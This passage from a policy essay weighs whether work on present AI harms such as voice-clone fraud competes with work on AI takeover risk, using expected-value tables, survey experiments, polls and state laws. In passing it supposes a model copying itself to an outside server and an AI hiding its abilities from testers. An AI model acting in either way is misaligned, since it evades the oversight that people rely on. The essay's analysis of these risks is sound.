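This makes it harder to say whether reducing present harms makes takeoff safer. Visible harms may persuade people to demand strict controls on AI. In that case, a very successful campaign against fraud would remove some of the pressure for controls that also reduce the risk of takeover. It would be cruel to leave parents unprotected from scammers for that reason, but the indirect effect of helping them could be negative. If anger about the harms instead leads to political violence or deadlock, reducing them would make takeoff safer. Jedlička thinks either kind of path is possible and that nobody can predict the timing.

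### A takeoff too fast for society to matter

Someone who expects AI to improve itself inside a company within weeks could reject the argument that a weakened society makes takeoff more dangerous. On this view, the outcome would depend on whether the developers had aligned the model and secured its computers. Excellent courts and trustworthy news wouldn't help a country respond, because voters would hear about the takeoff too late.

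But much of what developers can do depends on decisions governments make beforehand. Legislators decide whether inspectors may examine unreleased models, whether a company has to report an alarming test result, and who may order it to stop training or disconnect a data centre. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for international monitoring, strict rules for development and a coordinated emergency response. None of these can be set up in the few weeks of a fast takeoff. The faster someone expects takeoff to be, the more it matters that governments act before it starts, and a badly polarised legislature may fail to do so.

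Distrust could also lead people to ignore a real warning. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss true and damaging evidence by calling it a deepfake. If a recording leaked of a company's engineers discussing a model that had copied itself to an outside server, the company could say it was fake, and a regulator might need days to check. Or a minister might call a data centre's night manager and order her to cut the power. If she had already had three fake calls from ministers that month, she would probably hang up.

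A reliable way to prove who is calling would help her, and the engineer would be building something similar for banks. Preventing students from cheating on essays or clearing a backlog of benefits appeals would help her much less. In a fast takeoff, the condition of a few agencies and the people who run them would matter far more than the general health of society.

A competent government could also make takeoff more dangerous. It could use its powers to seize the leading AI company and speed up its work, which a paralysed government might be unable to do. The reply to the objection works only if governments would use their powers mainly to reduce the danger.

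### How large the effect would have to be

Suppose a programme against some present harm does 10 units of good directly, and avoiding an existential catastrophe is worth 10,000 units. If the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its indirect benefit is also 10 units (0.001 × 10,000).

Safety work that costs the same and lowers the risk by 0.5 points is worth 50 units. The programme provides 10 units directly, so to match the safety work it would also have to lower the risk by 0.4 points, which is worth the other 40.

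| Programme's effect on the risk | Direct benefit | Indirect benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.1 points | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| No effect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lowers it by 0.4 points | 10 | 40 | 50 |

These are big effects. Lifland supposed that $3 billion of work on AI risk might achieve a reduction of 0.1 points. For smaller projects, the ratio is more useful. With these numbers, the programme has to be 80% as good at preventing catastrophe as work designed for that purpose, even though that isn't its main aim.

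A larger catastrophe makes a programme's side effects on risk matter more, but it also makes it harder for them to outweigh work aimed directly at the catastrophe. If avoiding catastrophe is worth 100,000 units, the programme's indirect benefit matches its direct benefit once it lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. But the safety work is then worth 500 units, and the programme would have to lower the risk by 0.49 percentage points for its total benefit to match that.

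The comparison also depends on how much the safety work lowers the risk. If the safety work lowered it by less than 0.1 points, the programme in the first example would do more good through its direct benefit alone, provided the programme didn't raise the risk.

Nobody has measured how much any programme against present harms changes the risk of catastrophe, but one could estimate it by breaking it into parts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that takeoff will depend on a public decision, such as whether to order a pause, that the programme raises the chance of a good decision by 1 percentage point, and that a good decision lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. The programme then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, which is worth 3 units in the original example. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff might replace the 30% with 3%, leaving 0.3 units.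 To match the safety work under the original assumptions, the programme would have to raise the chance of a good decision by about 13 points, which seems unlikely for a programme such as better fraud checks.

All these inputs are invented, but researchers could gather evidence on some of them. They could compare how countries with different levels of trust and polarisation handled Covid or financial crises, allowing for differences in wealth and geography. They could also run exercises in which teams of officials respond to a dangerous AI, with some teams randomly chosen to receive fake messages. Kasirzadeh proposes simulating how damage spreads between systems and looking for early signs that recovery is becoming harder. A simulation would help only if it could reproduce past crises, because modellers could otherwise get almost any result by changing their assumptions.

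Records of how people use chatbots would help test the claim that degradation is itself the catastrophe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches real conversations for signs that people leave with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. It suggests that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the AI distorts their members' judgement, more and more important work could drift away from what people value. Researchers could check whether this happens in particular workplaces. They would also need to check whether people recover their judgement when they stop using the AI, to tell a temporary bad habit from the start of permanent disempowerment.

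The engineer could collect some evidence when she tries out her checks at a bank, by measuring whether staff act faster on genuine urgent calls as well as whether they stop more fake ones. If they do, she could repeat the trial with the people who would have to answer an emergency call about AI.

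## Whether work on one kind of harm takes resources from the other

If the engineer turned down the fraud job to work on a video game, nobody would be safer from scammers or from superhuman AI. Her friend's advice to decline makes sense only if she would do something more useful instead. Likewise, calling a harm a lower priority matters in practice only if the money, staff, attention or political will spent on it could and would otherwise go to something more important.

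These four resources are limited in different ways. An engineer can give each hour to only one employer, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Attention can grow, because a frightening story about AI may make people read more about AI in general. Political will is somewhere in between, because a legislature has few days for debate but one bill can deal with several problems.

### The charge of distraction and its opposite

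Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI might destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, responded that week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a military drone contract and says the company then forced her out, which Google denies. She thought Hinton's warnings were distracting people from "what's real on the ground", especially the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. Hinton had said that concerns about AI's harm to marginalised people were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone could say those harms weren't existential.

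The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made a more philosophical version of the charge in 2025, in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets far too much attention and money. They accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think longtermism prevents this, because no present harm can compete with countless future lives, and violating someone's rights becomes one more harm to outweigh. They also think the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because their profits are safe unless AI escapes control, at which point profits would no longer matter.

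As Alexander's argument showed, the point about longtermism largely doesn't apply to people who fear for those alive today. The strength of the point about profits depends on what the worried people ask for. Research grants cost AI companies nothing, but a slowdown would cost them a lot, and by September 2026 some of their leaders were calling for one. A critic could answer that those leaders expect to help write the rules.

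People who worry about superhuman AI have the opposite complaint, that present harms may crowd out preparation for something that hasn't happened yet, because present harms have identifiable victims and voters understand them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk as speculative. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but at the 2025 summit in Paris policymakers moved away from existential risk. That shows preparation losing attention, but not necessarily to present harms, since ministers who stop discussing extinction may turn to investment and growth rather than to fraud and bias.

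### Money and staff

Müller and Spielkamp support their charge with a figure of $336 million, which the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 overview, so it was already old when they used it. It also can't show that work on present harms lost funding, because that depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of a project at GiveWell, which recommends health charities. If it had not funded work on AI risk, it might well have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of welfare algorithms.

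Funders kept supporting work on present harms after extinction became a popular subject in 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, some well after the spring's warnings about extinction. In November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms, though they set no timetable. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so funding could have shifted later. But the two causes seem to have had mostly different donors.

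AI safety and AI ethics also have mostly different researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations took place within safety or within ethics, and a few people provided most of the links between the two fields. Much of that separation could arise by chance. If researchers mixed at random, 50% of collaborations would be within a field if the fields were equal in size, and 68% if one had four fifths of the researchers (0.8² + 0.2²). Even so, an established ethics researcher is unlikely to drop bias audits for work on AI takeover.

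The two fields probably compete for staff earlier, when people choose a career, and for those whose skills suit both. Graduates who follow 80,000 Hours' advice may never consider consumer protection. A good security engineer could protect a bank's customers or an AI company's unreleased models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which examined 3,555 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Both fields will therefore want to hire people who know how to audit a model.

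### Attention

The charge that existential risk distracts from present harms is usually about attention, and experiments have tested it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, run in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups.

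Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk on these ratings.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
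| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four of them would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

The 0.42-point drop is the only result that supports the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. It was less than 5% of the scale, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and didn't reappear in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about existential risk made people rate AI as *more* capable of immediate harm. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

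*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, treats this as settling the matter. I think it settles a narrower question. People can rate every danger highly, but an editor has only one front page. Reading five headlines once is also a weak imitation of months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The result also has little bearing on Whittaker's complaint, which was mainly about who controls AI. A person could stop asking who owns biased algorithms while staying just as worried about them.

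Online behavior in 2023 fits the experiments. After that spring's warnings about extinction, Google searches for algorithmic bias and for leading AI ethics researchers held steady or rose, though copyright may have been an exception. Whittaker, Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. But AI in general was becoming more popular, so these researchers might have gained even more followers without the warnings.

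Some people also point out that environmentalists rarely accuse climate scientists of distracting from habitat loss. But most people who care about either climate change or habitat loss care about both, so they have little reason to complain even if there is a trade-off.

The surge of public alarm in September 2026 was a bigger test. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in *The Intercept*, renewed the charge and named data centres and AI weapons as the neglected subjects. In November the business professor Ethan Mollick told Axios that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from things like jobs and schools, as reported by Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thinks people should worry about an apocalypse, but he fears they won't be able to talk about anything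 else.

Polls don't support that so far. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 53% also expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. That question doesn't quite separate present from future harm, since a person could use AI to engineer a pandemic.

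Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry about jobs had been rising before September. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes an October survey by Chapman University that found Americans more afraid of AI's effects on politics and the economy than of climate change. If AI is taking attention from anything, it may be from problems unrelated to AI.

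### Political will

Voters' concern doesn't automatically become law. In October 2023, a few months after the first wave of extinction warnings, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI summit a few days later looks more like a case of existential risk crowding out present harms, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to existential risk. The organisers had said that other national and international bodies were already handling present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but a standards committee doesn't get the attention from prime ministers that a summit does.

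The public now seems to want action on both kinds of harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, so at least one of the subjects Lennard described as neglected was getting political attention.

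A politician still has to choose which bill to fight for. Senator Bernie Sanders has long campaigned on workers' rights, and in 2026 he also took up the risk of human extinction from AI. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised him in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). Workers lost something if his staff would otherwise have drafted a bill on layoffs, but they gained if the proposed ban brings people into a coalition that later passes both bills.

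Existential risk could also become a partisan issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the September poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. A campaign that joined the two causes might bring each one the other's opponents as well as its supporters.

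### Measures that could serve both aims

The two kinds of work compete less for resources where one measure reduces both harms. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that both kinds of harm arise because developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend, and because competition pushes them to release it before checking. For example, one American health system used an algorithm to give more care to patients with greater needs. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it gave those patients less care than they needed. A far more powerful AI that pursued the wrong goal would repeat this failure on a larger scale.

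Some critics of the focus on existential risk think nobody needs to make that risk a priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that researchers who tackle tangible problems will reduce existential risk along the way. This holds when the two kinds of harm share causes, but not for dangers that have no present counterpart. For example, complaints from fraud victims wouldn't reveal that an AI company was secretly automating its own research.

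*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" describe very different futures, but their authors agree on many policies. In a joint essay in Asterisk, they say developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. They want independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to understand what companies are doing. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though two of them doubt that one is possible.

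Several states have turned parts of this list into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes two of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further on audits, requiring them every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

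These laws mostly wouldn't help a family that receives a scam call in their daughter's voice. A small company that sells voice-cloning software falls far below New York's revenue threshold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ten thousand separate frauds of $20,000 each would total only $200 million, and they wouldn't count as one incident anyway. The laws serve both aims in principle, but legislators wrote them with catastrophe in mind.

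Legislators could change that by adding widespread fraud or psychological harm to the incidents that companies must report. The same officials would then have more to read, and a report of a model copying itself to an outside server might wait behind a thousand reports of scams. Two separate queues, with enough staff for both, would be better.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on takeover risk |
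|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Large, if they cover ordinary harms | Large, if companies report internal incidents |
| Independent audits | Large for bias, flattery and fraud, if auditors test for them | Large, if auditors can see unreleased models |
| Technical experts in government | Moderate | Large |
| Faster repair of software flaws | Large for hacking, none for dependence | Moderate |
| Refunds for fraud victims, or supervised exams | Large | Close to none |
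| Research on controlling AI that is smarter than its overseers | Small | Possibly very large |

These judgements are rough, and most are conditional. Measures that address both kinds of harm move the competition for resources from the legislature to the auditor's schedule, where it is usually easier to settle because one visit can cover both. An auditor with a month to examine a model still has to divide the days between checking whether it flatters lonely users and checking whether it hides its abilities from testers.

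Mollick's proposal may belong in the table too. He wants policy to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. That would protect jobs, and it might also slow gradual disempowerment by keeping people skilled and necessary. It would do little to stop an AI that takes over from inside a laboratory.

### Where the aims conflict

Both sides in the Asterisk essay think the diffusion of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use AI against hackers. But neither side wants people to force AI into everything as fast as possible. A hospital that quickly adopts AI to repair its software is safer from criminals and a misaligned AI. If it adopts AI just as quickly to decide who gets treated, though, it may lose the staff who could notice mistakes. Slowing adoption everywhere would protect those staff but leave the software vulnerable.

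This conflict is easier to handle one task at a time. Technicians can test a software repair before installing it and undo it if it fails. But nobody can easily test whether an AI was right to refuse a patient, and the patient may not get another chance. Governments could therefore help hospitals with software repairs and require humans to decide whether to refuse a patient. But a hospital may buy both tools in one contract, and a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to switch on both.

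Control over powerful models raises a harder conflict, which more funding would not resolve. If only three companies are allowed to train them, inspectors have only three companies to watch, but the restriction also entrenches the handful of corporations that Whittaker wants to hold to account. If anyone can download and modify the models, power is less concentrated, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. People who mainly fear takeover will usually prefer to restrict training to a few companies, while those who mainly fear corporate power will prefer open models.

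Privacy is another example. AI companies can catch scammers and would-be bioterrorists by monitoring what users type. The same records would help a government find its critics.

### Dividing effort when the date is uncertain

Someone with limited time has to choose projects before these disputes end. Suppose the engineer thinks takeoff is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 10, and she could do two projects, one after the other. The bank checks would take her 1 year to build and then prevent 10 units of harm a year until takeoff, without further work from her. A piece of safety research would be worth 100 units if she finished it before takeoff and nothing otherwise. She would need 2 years to learn the field and 2 more to do the research.

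Her friend is an experienced safety researcher. He could finish the research in 2 years but would need 3 years to build the checks, because he knows nothing about banks.

| Who, and in what order | Takeoff in 3 years | Takeoff in 10 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, fraud first | 20 | 190 | 105 |
| Engineer, safety first | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| Researcher, fraud first | 0 | 170 | 85 |
| Researcher, safety first | 100 | 150 | 125 |

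They have the same beliefs about takeoff and value the projects equally, yet they should start with different ones. Shorter timelines don't change this. If the engineer raised the chance of takeoff in 3 years to 80%, starting with the fraud checks would be worth 54 units and starting with the safety research 30. If takeoff comes in 3 years, she can't finish the research whichever she does first, so the checks are the only useful thing she can make. Even if the research were worth 1,000 units, she should build the checks first.

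That last result is fragile because it depends on there being only two possible takeoff dates. She finishes the safety research after 4 years if she starts with it, and after 5 if she starts with fraud. A substantial chance of takeoff during the fifth year could therefore reverse the order, especially if the research is worth 1,000 units.

Her skills may also suit some kinds of safety work better than others. Suppose she could spend 1 year protecting an AI company's unreleased models from theft, and that this work was also worth 100 units. She could finish both projects before the earlier date. Doing the fraud project first would be worth 155 units and doing the security project first 145, so the order would hardly matter. Looking for such a project would help her more than refining her forecast.

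A funder has more freedom, because it can hire both the engineer for the bank and the researcher for the laboratory. But the supply of experienced safety researchers is limited. If a funder has $10 million and those researchers can make good use of only $6 million before takeoff, it can spend the other $4 million on training newcomers, who will help only if takeoff is late, or on checks at the bank that start working next year. The sooner the funder expects takeoff, the better the checks look compared with the training.
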